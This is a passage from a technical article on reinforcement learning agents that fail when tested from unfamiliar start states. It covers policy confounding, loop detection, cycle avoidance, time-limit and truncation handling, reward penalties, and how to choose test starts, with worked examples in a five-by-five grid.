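As the policy improves, the advantage gives the common case a shrinking weight and the rare mistake a large negative one. With unlimited data, Q and the advantage would give the same average update. But a small batch may contain no visits without the key, and then Q's weight of 1 strongly reinforces "move right at location 6", while the advantage's weight of 0.006 hardly does.

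Most PPO implementations then *normalize* the advantages, rescaling them within each batch to a standard size. When every visit in a batch has the key, this can turn tiny advantages back into large ones. Suau tested the effect over ten seeds. PPO with unnormalized advantages performed well on the training and evaluation versions of all three environments, while PPO with Q as its weight did poorly on the evaluation versions. PPO with normalized advantages also failed the evaluation in Key2Door. Larger batches helped the Q-based agents in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in Frozen T-Maze.

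A fixed start therefore doesn't always cause the failure. From the same start in the same corridor, PPO succeeded or failed on the displaced test depending on one normalization step. Suau hypothesizes that normalization also explains the 2023 results, but this is less certain because the newer experiments differ in other ways, including a visible key and a learning rate four times as high.

### Evidence from outside the three grids

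All of these are toy environments designed to expose the problem. Suau and colleagues describe them as teaching examples and leave open how common policy confounding is in realistic settings. Suau also draws no conclusion about whether advantages would help in more complex environments. As earlier evidence of the problem, the 2023 paper cites Atari agents that memorized action sequences and simulated robots that depended on their usual postures.

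Later work suggests that the problem can also hold back training itself. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) tests agents in a maze where chance sends them into an upper corridor or, less often, a lower one. At the end of either corridor, moving right is safe. Moving up earns a large reward in the upper corridor and a much larger penalty in the lower one. As long as the agent always moves right, the two end cells are worth the same, and PPO's network came to encode them identically. PPO could then do no better than move right in both, for a return of about 4.8. The paper's own method also trains the network to predict rewards and next states, and limits how far each update can change the policy. It kept the two cells distinct and reached about 8. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports a related limitation in MuZero, a program that plans using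 a learned model of its environment. The model evaluates unseen policies poorly, which limits how much planning can improve the current one.

A large replay buffer protected DQN in the grid worlds, but replaying old data can introduce a confounder when the learner lacks information the earlier policy used. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2026) describes a two-step task in which the best second action is to repeat the first. Suppose the data comes from an agent with memory that always repeats its first action. A learner that receives only the second observation finds a reward of 1 after either action and wrongly concludes that the choice doesn't matter. On Atari games, Pan and Schölkopf compared data from agents that used their full history with data from agents limited to the same short history as the learner,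 and the aggregate score differed by about 10%.

Language-model agents can learn similar shortcuts from cues that come from researchers rather than from the agent's own policy. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on factual questions, which benefit from web search, and mathematics questions, which benefit from running code. In one experiment they attached a meaningless web-index label to the factual questions. When they later put the label on school-level mathematics problems, the agent searched the web for 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the label. Labels suggesting code, attached to the mathematics questions, had no comparable effect. The agent had improved at the factual questions during training but not at the mathematics, and Yang and colleagues found shortcuts only for the tool it had learned to use well. PPO's shortcut in the grid worlds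 also appeared where the agent had become good at its task.

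## Why does a displaced agent get stuck instead of taking a longer way?

Many routes lead from the middle of the five-by-five room to the goal, and even an indirect one takes only a few extra moves. A person who bumped into a wall would try another direction, but the greedy agent with 20 untrained cells pushes against the wall until time runs out. Its policy assigns one action to each cell, and hitting the wall changes neither the agent's cell nor its policy, so it repeats the same action.

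### One repeated state means an endless loop

Suppose the environment has a finite number |S| of states and is deterministic, so each action in each state has exactly one outcome. Suppose also that the policy is deterministic and memoryless, so it picks one action per state and uses no other information. If f(s, a) is the state that follows action a in state s, policy and environment together define a single function:

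$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t), \qquad F(s) = f(s, \pi(s))$$

1. If the agent is in the same state at steps i and j, with i < j, then s_{i+1} = F(s_i) = F(s_j) = s_{j+1}. The same holds for every later step, so the agent repeats the moves between the two visits forever.
2. That cycle can't contain an end state, because the episode would have stopped there the first time. An agent that revisits a state therefore never finishes.
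3. An agent that does finish never repeats a state on the way. It passes through at most |S| states and needs at most |S| − 1 moves.

In the 25-cell room, such an agent reaches the goal within 24 moves or not at all. A longer time limit doesn't help an agent that is stuck in a loop.

If the policy acts on a partial observation, a repeated observation doesn't prove that the agent is in a loop, though a repeated full state still does. If the policy has memory, the argument applies to pairs of state and memory contents, and there can be far more than |S| such pairs. Some kinds of memory don't help much. An agent that receives its last four camera frames can still oscillate between two cells, because after a few steps the stack of frames also repeats. A step counter never repeats within an episode, so an agent that reads one can be lost without being in a cycle.

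Language-model agents that call software tools can get stuck repeating calls even though they have a record of their earlier ones. *DeLoop* (2026) describes an agent that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It ran the same search three times without marking the server it had found, so the search kept returning the same coordinates. The paper's "loop rate" is the share of runs with at least one repeated call and result, so it can include runs that later recover.

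### Telling the failures apart

A log of positions and actions is enough to identify most failures. In the first four rows of this table, the agent is stuck, meaning that it makes no progress although the goal is still reachable.

| Failure | Example in a grid | Observable sign | Goal still reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing against a wall | The agent in the top row keeps choosing "up" | Same position and same action at every step | Yes |
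| Oscillation | One cell's action is "up" and the action in the cell above is "down" | Position alternates between two cells | Yes |
| Longer loop | The agent circles a pillar | A longer sequence of states repeats exactly | Yes |
| Aimless wandering | The agent keeps searching the wrong room | Few exact repeats, but no lasting drop in the distance to the goal | Yes |
| Ending in a hazard | The agent steps into lava | The episode ends early, without the goal | Not after the last step |
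| A state no policy can leave | The agent drops into a pit with no exit | A search from that state finds no route to the goal | No |

*Extrapolation in Gridworld Markov-Decision Processes* (Charniak, 2020) describes agents that got stuck against walls or in loops. In an earlier experiment on the Atari game Amidar, the test began with one fewer enemy than in training, and the agent never left its starting place because it kept trying to enter a wall. Charniak's own agents moved in a walled grid with 25 open squares. They used Q-learning to estimate a value for each action, then always chose the action with the highest estimate. After training on between one and 16 combinations of start and goal, they completed only 5% to 9% of tests with new goal positions. Almost all the failures were infinite loops, such as moving up from one cell and back down from the cell above it. The goal had moved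 as well as the agent, so these percentages don't measure the effect of changing the start alone.

Agents in simulated buildings can get caught in longer loops. *MemoNav* (2022) compares its navigation agent with an earlier one, VGM, which spent much of its time circling in narrow passages and sometimes got stuck in the bottleneck between two rooms. MemoNav's agent, which selects the memories relevant to its goal, used those steps to explore instead.

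Wandering is harder to detect because the agent may never return to exactly the same state. In *VLD* (2025), an agent navigates by a learned estimate of its distance to the goal. Most of its failures were timeouts in which it kept exploring places that only looked like the right one. To detect wandering, a tester needs the true shortest-path distance to the goal at each step. Straight-line distance can mislead, because a good route around a wall may begin by moving away from the goal.

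### Traps made by the policy and traps made by the environment

A loop is a trap made by the policy if a different policy could leave it, and a trap made by the environment if none could. Ameloot and Van den Bussche (2015), in *On the convergence of cycle detection for navigational reinforcement learning*, give a procedure that can separate the two. Begin with L₁, the set of goal states. Then repeatedly add every state that has a safe step into the set:

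$$L_i = L_{i-1} \cup \{\, s : \text{some action in } s \text{ has all its possible outcomes in } L_{i-1} \,\}$$

When the set stops growing, it contains every state from which some policy is guaranteed to reach the goal without revisiting a state. In the room with the goal in one corner, the set includes every cell after eight rounds, so if an agent loops there, its policy is the cause. In environments with chance, the test is stricter than necessary because it rejects any action that sometimes leaves the agent in the same state, although repeating the action would eventually work.

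In the original version of Spanner, a standard planning problem, the environment can trap an agent. The agent walks along a corridor collecting spanners, needs one for each nut at the far end, and can't go back for a spanner it has passed. If a tester places the agent beyond a spanner it needs, no policy can avoid failure. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2022) uses a version that allows backward moves, which removes the trap.

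Lava combines the two, because no policy can help an agent already in it, but a better policy would have kept the agent out. The tester should therefore check whether the goal was reachable from the test start before checking the place where the episode ended. If the goal was reachable from the start and moves are deterministic, the policy caused the failure, and the mistake was the move into the first state with no route to the goal.

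### Do random actions free the agent?

The proof fails if the agent sometimes acts at random, because it can then leave a cycle by chance. How long that takes depends on how far it must move against its greedy actions. Suppose the agent in the room takes a uniformly random action 10% of the time, and its greedy action is "up" in all 20 cells above row 0. At each step, it moves down with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025 and chooses "up" with probability 0.9 + 0.025 = 0.925. Otherwise, with probability 0.05, it chooses a sideways move, which doesn't change its row.

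Let h_k be the expected number of steps to get one row lower, starting k rows below the top. In the top row, "up" does nothing and the agent simply waits for a random "down", so h₀ = 1/0.025 = 40. In a lower row, a move up means that the agent has to come back down before it can try again:

$$h_k = 1 + 0.05\,h_k + 0.925\,(h_{k-1} + h_k) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h_k = 40 + 37\,h_{k-1}$$

This gives h₁ = 1,520, h₂ = 56,280 and h₃ = 2,082,400. The journey from the top row to row 0 takes the sum:

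$$40 + 1{,}520 + 56{,}280 + 2{,}082{,}400 = 2{,}140{,}240 \text{ steps}$$

With a limit of 100 steps, the agent would get there in roughly one episode in 20,000. More noise shortens the wait dramatically:

| Share of random actions | Chance of "down" | Chance of "up" | Expected steps from the top row to row 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.025 | 0.925 | 2,140,240 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.625 | 1,552 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 40 |

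An agent that ignored its training would get down more than 50,000 times as fast as one that followed it 90% of the time. But random actions can also make an agent fail from the training start, where the greedy agent never does. A random "up" occasionally takes it off row 0, and from there following the policy usually takes it to the top.

The same 10% noise is enough to escape a shallower trap. Suppose the learned actions in two neighbouring cells of row 1 each lead to the other cell, and walls leave row 0 as the only way out. The greedy agent would move back and forth forever. With noise, each step has a 0.025 chance of moving it onto the learned path, so it escapes after 40 steps on average and within 100 steps in 92% of episodes. It needs only one lucky move, whereas the agent in the top row needs four, and the policy undoes its progress between them.

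Experiments also give mixed results. In Charniak's grid, agents trained with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that samples its actions, completed 18% to 28% of tests, about three times the rate of the greedy Q-learners. But the two groups also differed in training method, so the improvement may not come from randomness alone. Charniak also tried sampling the Q-learners' actions, which helped greatly but led to odd behaviour that Charniak could not explain.

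Random escape moves made an agent worse at finding household objects in simulated rooms. Du, Yu and Zheng (2020), in *Learning Object Relation Graph and Tentative Policy for Visual Navigation*, treated the agent as deadlocked when its current view matched an earlier one in the same episode. The agent found its target in 66.6% of episodes without help. A second network trained to suggest escape moves raised this to 69.3%, while random escape moves lowered it to 62.3%. For targets at least five steps away, random moves cut success from 57.4% to 49.5%. One of the agent's six actions declares the search finished, and the episode counts as a failure if the target isn't in view and close by. If the random moves included that action, some of the loss came from ending episodes too soon.

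### When the agent can't tell which environment it is in

Ideally, an agent would act randomly only where its training left the right action uncertain. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea formally. An agent that has only walked along row 0 has no data on what "down" does in row 4. Its training data D fit a room with no inner walls, a room with a wall under the top row, and many others. P(M | D) is the probability of each candidate environment M, given the data.

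A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a decision problem in which the agent's observations leave out part of the state. In the *epistemic POMDP* of Ghosh and colleagues, the missing part is the identity of the environment. Each episode draws one candidate M from P(M | D) and keeps it to the end, and the agent observes its state in M but not which M it is in. If the real environment follows the same prior probabilities used to compute P(M | D), a policy's expected test return is its average over the candidates:

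$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[ J_M(\pi) \right]$$

Even if the agent can observe everything in the room, not knowing which environment it is in has the same effect as hidden information. A known, fully observed environment always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless, but a partially observed one (a POMDP) may not. A failed move is evidence about which environment the agent is in, and only a policy with memory can use it. A policy without memory can at least try different moves by acting randomly. For an agent that has to find a printer with incomplete information about where it is, Kaelbling (1996) notes that any deterministic policy without memory needs infinitely many steps on average. The average is infinite if the agent loops forever from even one possible start.

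Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with pictures of clothing. The agent has to name the item in a picture, losing a point for each wrong guess, until it is right or has had 20 tries. After training on 10,000 pictures, a DQN agent either named the item in a new picture on its first guess or repeated the same wrong answer to the end. Two variants matched its training performance and did better on the new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely.

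For a memoryless agent in this task, they derive the best probabilities. If label y is right with probability p_y and the agent guesses it with probability π_y each time, the expected number of wrong guesses (without a limit on tries) is

$$\sum_y p_y \left( \frac{1}{\pi_y} - 1 \right)$$

The average number of wrong guesses is smallest when π_y is proportional to √p_y. With two labels that have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the best memoryless agent guesses the first two-thirds of the time and the second one-third of the time, and averages 0.8 wrong guesses. An agent that guesses the likelier label first, remembers that guess, and switches if it was wrong averages 0.2. An agent that always guesses the likelier label is wrong forever in one case out of five.

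A common way to make agents more random is an entropy bonus, an extra reward during training for keeping the action probabilities spread out. Ghosh and colleagues show that it can help in some goal-reaching problems, but they also prove that it can fail badly, using a tree of left-or-right choices. The reward is at either the far-left or the far-right end, with equal probability, and any other ending sends the agent back to the top. The best memoryless policy tosses a coin at the top and then keeps going the same way, so it succeeds on half of its descents. A deterministic policy follows the same path every time and never finds the reward in at least one of the two trees. Now suppose that a bonus makes the agent random everywhere, so that after the first choice it turns the wrong way 10% of the time. With 50 choices in a row, its chance of success on each descent is

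$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.9^{49} \approx 0.003$$

It needs about 350 descents on average, compared with two for the best memoryless policy. The agent should act randomly only at the top, where it is uncertain.

Their method, LEEP, approximates this by training four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels. The final policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales these probabilities to sum to 1, so it acts more randomly where the four disagree. On unseen levels, LEEP beat PPO with an entropy bonus in three of four video games and matched it in the fourth. These tests used new levels, so they don't measure start shift, but the framework explicitly covers agents that could train only from particular initial states.

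### Refusing to go round again

An agent that remembers which states it has visited can escape a loop without retraining. Ståhlberg and colleagues trained neural networks on small planning problems to estimate how far each state is from the goal, then tested them on 269 larger problems. The greedy policy always moves to the neighbouring state with the lowest estimate. With *cycle avoidance*, the agent keeps a list of visited states and moves to the best neighbour that isn't on it.

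| Type of problem | Problems | Solved by plain greedy policy | Solved with cycle avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, Delivery, Gripper and Miconic | 171 | 171 | 171 |
| Logistics | 28 | 0 | 17 |
| Reward | 15 | 3 | 11 |
| Spanner, with backward moves | 41 | 24 | 30 |
| Visitall | 14 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 269 | 209 (77%) | 243 (90%) |

The Logistics solutions did take a longer way. On problems that an optimal planner also solved, they took almost ten times as many steps in total. The network could not determine which city a package was in while it was inside a vehicle. When the researchers supplied the missing facts, the agent solved all 28 problems with cycle avoidance, but still only four without it. Cycle avoidance can't make up for useless estimates. Networks trained towards a stricter target solved none of the Blocks problems with or without it.

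The same rule keeps the agent from getting stuck in the five-by-five room. Suppose it breaks ties in the order up, down, left, right, and skips any move that leads to a visited cell or into a wall. From the centre, it moves up to the top row, left one cell, and down that column to row 0, where it follows the learned path to the goal. This takes ten moves, while the shortest route takes four. With this rule, the agent reaches the goal from all 24 other cells, including the 20 that training never covered.

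Cycle avoidance requires an agent to predict where each action leads and to recognise a state exactly, which many agents cannot do. It can also cause a new kind of failure, because it forbids an agent in a dead-end corridor from retracing its steps. A run counted as a failure in the experiments if the agent had no unvisited neighbour left.

*Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Jain, Okumura and colleagues, 2025) uses a more forgiving rule for teams of simulated robots in crowded grids. When the neural policy always took its top-rated action, it often oscillated between two positions. Sampling actions was more robust but gave worse routes. The researchers kept the deterministic policy and added a check on the last few steps. If a robot that hasn't reached its goal returns to a recent position with the same robots around it, a simple rule that favours the shortest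 path to the goal takes over. The check includes neighbouring robots because the same cell with different robots nearby is a different state.

Ameloot and Van den Bussche turn the idea into a learning method. Whenever their agent revisits a state before reaching a reward, it picks a random action and stores it as its policy for that state. They prove that the policy eventually converges on any task where every state passes their backward check, provided the agent doesn't keep missing some possible updates forever. However, an agent that did this during a random-start test would still be learning, so its score would no longer measure the policy that training produced.

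Designers can also penalise loops in training. Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026), in *PokeRL*, trained PPO agents on the opening of the video game Pokémon Red. Early agents paced between two tiles, pressed the same button repeatedly, or spun on the spot. Training encouraged the pacing because it earned small rewards for movement. The spinning came from the controls, in which one press turns the character and a second moves it. Neither of these two loops was caused by unfamiliar states.

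Mudireddy and Patibandla's remedy has three layers. The first counts visits to each position and subtracts a small amount of reward after more than three visits and a larger amount after more than five. The second searches the last 20 actions for repeating patterns, and the third penalises an agent that keeps returning close to a recent position. They called an episode a loop episode if the agent visited one position more than ten times or the pattern detector fired more than 20 times. The share of loop episodes fell from 41.2% to 4.7%, in samples of 1,000 episodes each.

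The measure uses the same visit counts and action patterns that the penalties target, so we would expect a large drop if the agent learned to avoid the penalties. The drop doesn't show that the agent got further in the game. With the full system, the agent left the first house in about 65% of episodes, but Mudireddy and Patibandla don't compare this with an agent trained without the loop penalties.

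They also gave the agent a map of the tiles it had visited, which raised the average number of distinct positions per episode from 34.2 to 48.1. The map records only whether the agent has visited a tile, so it doesn't change while the agent paces between two visited tiles. A deterministic policy that uses this map can therefore loop forever. A map that counted visits would instead change with every step.

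## How do time limits and penalties turn a stuck agent into a score?

A stuck agent never reaches an ending, so its score depends on how long the tester lets it run and what each step costs. With a step penalty c and a time limit of T steps, an agent that collects no other reward finishes with a return of

$$-cT \quad\text{(undiscounted)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad -c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma} \quad\text{(discounted)}$$

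With a penalty of c = 1 point per step, raising the time limit from 100 to 1,000 steps increases a stuck agent's undiscounted loss from 100 to 1,000 points. With γ = 0.99, the discounted loss increases only from 63.4 to 100.0, because it can't exceed c/(1 − γ). If the environment also subtracts b points per collision, an agent that hits the wall k times loses another bk points before discounting.

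### Scoring the five-by-five room

The agent that learned only the bottom row walks to the goal from 4 of the 24 possible starts and pushes against the top wall from the other 20. Suppose each step costs 1 point and the goal pays 10. From its training start the agent scores 10 − 4 = 6, which is the best possible. Its four successful starts give returns of 6, 7, 8 and 9, or 30 in total, so its mean over random starts is

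$$\frac{30 - 20\,T}{24}$$

This is −82.1 for a limit of 100 steps and −832.1 for a limit of 1,000. The agent behaves the same way in both tests and succeeds from 16.7% of starts in both. Other scoring rules give other numbers for the same behaviour:

| Scoring rule | Stuck agent, T = 100 | Stuck agent, T = 1,000 | Policy optimal from every cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step, +10 at the goal | −82.1 | −832.1 | 5.83 |
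| The same, with an extra −1 per wall hit | −164.2 | −1,664.2 | 5.83 |
| −1 per step, +10 at the goal, discounted by 0.99 | −51.6 | −82.1 | 5.60 |
| 0 per step, +10 at the goal | 1.67 | 1.67 | 10 |

The wall penalty nearly doubles the loss because the agent spends almost all its time at the wall. In the 20 stuck episodes with a 100-step limit, only 30 of the 2,000 steps are free upward moves.

In the first row, each step added to the limit lowers the stuck agent's mean return by 0.83 points, so the score depends partly on the tester's choice of limit. A longer limit can even lower an agent's score while allowing it to reach the goal. An agent that needs 150 steps to find the goal times out and scores −100 under a limit of 100, but succeeds and scores −140 under a limit of 1,000.

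*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) demonstrates the effect on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must climb a hill and loses a point per step. The same algorithm ran with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. Shorter limits gave a better average score and much less variation between runs, because they cut off the worst episodes. Part of the improvement may be real, since each timeout during training also returns a stuck agent to the start, where it can learn something.

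When rewards are positive, a longer time limit inflates scores. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, note that in easy games such as Atlantis the agent never dies, so a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute limit. They compared Rainbow, then a leading Atari agent, with human world records. Its mean score was 14.9% of the record level with a 5-minute limit, 17.1% with a 30-minute limit and 24.5% with no limit.

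### When being stuck costs nothing

With no step penalty, the mean return in the room is ten times the success rate, whatever the time limit. But an agent that pushes against a wall until time runs out then scores 0, the same as one that ends the episode harmlessly without reaching the goal. If lava carries no penalty either, an agent that walks into it also scores 0. The MiniGrid version of the room gives a reward of 0 for every failure.

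The missing information matters in training too. *Self Punishment and Reward Backfill for Deep Q-Learning* (2020) observes that an agent that receives 0 for losing a game can't distinguish the losing state from a neutral one. In *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024), a policy pays 1 point each time it calls an expensive simulator and nothing when it doesn't. It could get the maximum return of 0 by never calling the simulator and never finishing. The designers therefore add a final penalty to every unfinished episode. If the budget is L calls and the policy has used l of them, the penalty is

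$$-(L-l)-1$$

An unfinished episode then totals −L − 1, one point below the worst possible finished one.

A stuck agent can also earn points. In the Atari game Bank Heist, Toromanoff and colleagues found an agent that collected the same reappearing bonus until time ran out. They recommend ending a game after five minutes without reward instead of capping total playing time. That rule wouldn't stop the Bank Heist loop, because the agent keeps earning reward. It also doesn't suit the five-by-five room, where even a good agent receives no positive reward before the goal.

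### Termination and truncation

A timeout is a truncation, whereas reaching the goal or falling into lava is a termination. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a car that has to complete a fixed number of laps. If the finish line is a termination, the car can cross it at a speed that would cause a crash a moment later, but if it is a truncation, the car should drive as though the race will go on.

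The difference matters to any learning method that *bootstraps*, meaning that it uses its own estimate of the next state's value to update its estimate of the present one. If V̂ is the current estimate, r the reward and s′ the next state, the target for the update is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the episode terminated} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a timeout} \end{cases}$$

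Older versions of the Gym library, Gymnasium's predecessor, returned the same "done" signal whether an episode terminated or was truncated, and put the cause in a separate field that many users overlooked. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled the two cases correctly. Gym 0.26 and later, and every version of Gymnasium, return separate "terminated" and "truncated" signals at each step.

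The user's learning code still has to compute the target, because the library doesn't. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* tells users to switch off bootstrapping only when "terminated" is true. It makes an exception for tasks where the limit is part of the problem, such as scoring as much as possible in 60 seconds. In those tasks, running out of time counts as termination, and the agent needs to observe how much time remains.

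Bootstrapping at a timeout also requires the right final state. Programs often run many copies of an environment at once and reset each copy automatically, so the next observation may belong to a new episode. With a fixed start, bootstrapping from that observation would assign the value of the training start to a stuck cell. To avoid this mistake, *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast routines for this part of training, requires a separately supplied value at a truncation. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*, version 1.0 in 2024 moved the automatic reset to the following step, which makes the true final observation easier to use.

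### What a mishandled timeout does to learned values

Suppose the agent pushes against the wall at −1 per step, with γ = 0.99. If it could do so forever, the value of that cell would be −100. Now suppose the learning code treats timeouts as true endings. An agent that spends the whole episode in one state perceives a 1/T chance of termination at each step there, as Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, point out. The learned value then settles around

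$$V = -1 + \gamma\left(1-\tfrac{1}{T}\right)V \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V = \frac{-1}{1-\gamma\,(1-1/T)}$$

For T = 100 this is −50.3, so being stuck looks only about half as bad as it is. The error also makes good cells look worse than they are. A move from two cells away to the cell beside the goal should have a target of −1 + 0.99 × 9 = 7.91, but if time runs out on that move, the target is −1.

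Pardo and colleagues tested three ways of handling the time limit in a grid with two goals, worth 50 and 20 points. The agent lost 1 point for each move and none for staying put. Each episode began in a random cell and lasted at most three steps.

- The standard agent treated timeouts as true endings and had no clock. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it couldn't get there in time.
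- The *time-aware* agent kept separate values for each number of remaining steps. It went to the nearest goal if it had time and otherwise stayed put, which is optimal for a three-step task.
- The agent with *partial-episode bootstrapping* had no clock either but bootstrapped at timeouts. It always headed for the 50-point goal, which is optimal if the limit exists only for training.

The standard agent's values mixed the two problems. From a cell not next to a goal, a third of its moves ran out of time and the rest bootstrapped from the next cell, so the learned value was

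$$v(s) = \tfrac{2}{3}\left(-1+\gamma \max_{s'} v(s')\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1)$$

The standard agent's estimate falls from 49 beside the larger goal to about 31 at two moves away, 20 at three and 12 at four. At four moves away, the true value is 0 for the three-step task, because no agent can cover four moves in three steps, and about 45 for the unlimited task, so the estimate of 12 is wrong for both.

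They also repeated an earlier experiment in a harder grid with a fixed start, a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. When the agent treated timeouts as true endings, larger replay buffers badly slowed its learning. Bootstrapping at timeouts made learning much faster and almost removed the effect of buffer size. With bootstrapping, a simulated one-legged hopper trained in 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. Using a different learning method, Reda and colleagues found that bootstrapping at timeouts clearly improved results for two other simulated bodies.

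Another remedy is to let training episodes run past the nominal limit. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds the return lost by stopping after n extra steps at r_max γⁿ/(1 − γ), where r_max is the largest reward per step. With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, running 459 extra steps is enough to keep the lost return below one point.

Pardo and colleagues note that if an agent always starts in the same state and its moves are deterministic, an optimal time-aware policy can rely on the clock alone. This "Watch the Time" shortcut fails as soon as a tester moves the agent. If the time limit is only a practical cutoff, bootstrapping avoids the distortion without giving the agent a clock.

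### When entering the hazard pays

Designers use step penalties to encourage short routes, but the penalties stop whenever the episode ends, even if the agent has failed. If lava ends the episode with a 10-point penalty and staying lost until the time limit loses 100 points, an agent that knows no route to the goal scores higher by stepping into the lava.

Even an agent with a fairly good route may prefer the lava. Suppose the lava is one step away, for a total of −11, and the goal is four steps away. Let q be the probability that the agent reaches the goal in four steps, and suppose that otherwise it stays lost until step 100. Heading for the goal is better only if

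$$6q - 100(1-q) > -11 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q > 0.84$$

With a limit of 1,000 steps, q has to exceed 0.98. An agent early in training seldom succeeds that reliably. It may therefore learn to enter the lava before it has learned to find the goal, and then stop collecting the experience it needs to improve.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general version for an idealised agent that knows its environment. Termination has an implicit value of 0. If all rewards are negative, 0 is the best value available, so the agent immediately takes an action that is certain to cause termination, if one exists. If rewards are never negative, 0 is the worst value, so the agent avoids certain termination.

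*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) found the same incentive in a simulated pendulum that accumulated penalties until it left a permitted region. Early termination created a false optimum where the controller left the region to avoid further penalties. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026), a robot arm had to reach a target past two pillars and received a penalty for every step. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the arm trained without an extra safety term ended up colliding in 100% of episodes. The penalty per step would explain this, but Hao did not test the cause and instead let episodes continue after a collision.

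A designer can remove the incentive by penalizing the hazard more than being lost, or by rewarding the agent for staying alive. Both have side effects. Hao warns that a very large collision penalty may overwhelm the reward for reaching the goal. When Reda and colleagues raised a simulated walker's survival bonus from 1 to 5 points per step, it learned to balance without stepping forward. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains a car-like robot to leave dead ends, subtracts 500 points for a crash. It adds a small reward for any movement to discourage freezing, but the robot would also get this reward for driving in circles.

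### What to report instead of one number

The same incentive distorts test scores. Suppose agent A reaches the goal from 20 of 24 starts, with an average return of 6, and gets stuck from the other four. Agent B reaches the goal from only four starts, with an average return of 7.5, and steps straight into lava from the other 20, for a return of −11 each time. B's mean return is −7.9 at any limit that gives it enough time to reach the goal from those four starts. A's mean return is −3.3 with a limit of 50 steps, −11.7 with a limit of 100 and −161.7 with a limit of 1,000. At limits of 78 steps or more, B has the higher mean return, although A reaches the goal five times as often.

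A tester should therefore report how episodes ended, with mean return as a supplement at most. For the agent that learned only the bottom row, a fuller report would read:

| Measure | Result in the five-by-five room |
|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% |
| Timeout rate | 83.3% |
| Hazard rate | 0% |
| Path length divided by the shortest path from the same start, successes only | 1.0 |
| Success rate at T = 100 and at T = 1,000 | 16.7% and 16.7% |

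The first three rates add up to 100% only if a hazard always ends the episode. Where it doesn't, Hao uses four outcomes: reaching the target with or without a collision, and timing out with or without one. In Hao's main experiment the simulated arm could pass through the pillars. When Hao widened the pillars after training, arms trained without the safety term still reached the target almost every time, but fewer than 10% of episodes were successes without a collision. (The pillars changed and the start did not, so this is not a start shift.)

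Path length has to be divided by the shortest possible length from the same start, because a four-move route is not optimal from every cell. This ratio also has to be reported with the success rate. The agent in the table has a perfect ratio of 1.0 because it takes a shortest route whenever it reaches the goal. With the no-revisiting rule described earlier, it would succeed from every cell, but its ten-move route from the centre would have a ratio of 2.5.

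Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, likewise measure steps to the goal separately from return. During training, they keep adding to the same return through every timeout until the agent reaches the goal. At −1 per step, three timeouts of 100 steps, a penalty of 20 for each reset and a final run of 25 steps give a return of −385. This total is suitable for a learning curve, but each timeout also moves the agent to a new starting state, so you can't tell from the total which start caused the trouble.

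The two time limits help separate slow agents from trapped ones. In this room, a deterministic, memoryless agent does no better with the longer limit. For an agent that takes random actions half the time, the longer limit would turn many timeouts into successes.

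## How should test starts be chosen, and how many are enough?

In the five-by-five room, a tester can try all 24 starting squares. Most environments have too many states for that, so the tester has to sample, and the sample can make the agent look better or worse than it is. Starts beside the training path are easy, while a state drawn at random from everything the simulator can represent may have no route to the goal.

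### From the training path outwards

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort states by how an agent could come to be in them. The *on-policy* states, S_on, are those the agent encounters with probability above a small threshold α when it follows its trained policy from the training start. The set S_reachable contains every state that some policy could encounter with probability above α. The *off-policy* and *unreachable* states are what remains:

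$$S_{\text{off}} = S_{\text{reachable}} \setminus S_{\text{on}}, \qquad S_{\text{unreachable}} = S \setminus S_{\text{reachable}}$$

Here S contains only states for which the environment's rules define what happens next, so a screen of random pixels doesn't count. (PPO is "on-policy" in a different sense, which concerns the data it learns from.)

| Test start | Example | How a tester can produce it |
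|---|---|---|
| Small perturbation | A simulated body stands with each joint slightly off its usual angle | Add noise to the training start |
| On-policy state | The third square of the bottom row, for the agent that learned only that row | Run the agent for a few steps and save the state |
| Off-policy state | A square in the top row of the same room | Use random actions, human players or other agents |
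| Unreachable state | A corner behind the start, in a grid where every move goes right | Edit the simulator's state directly |

A small perturbation is close to training, but the noise can produce a state of any of the three kinds.

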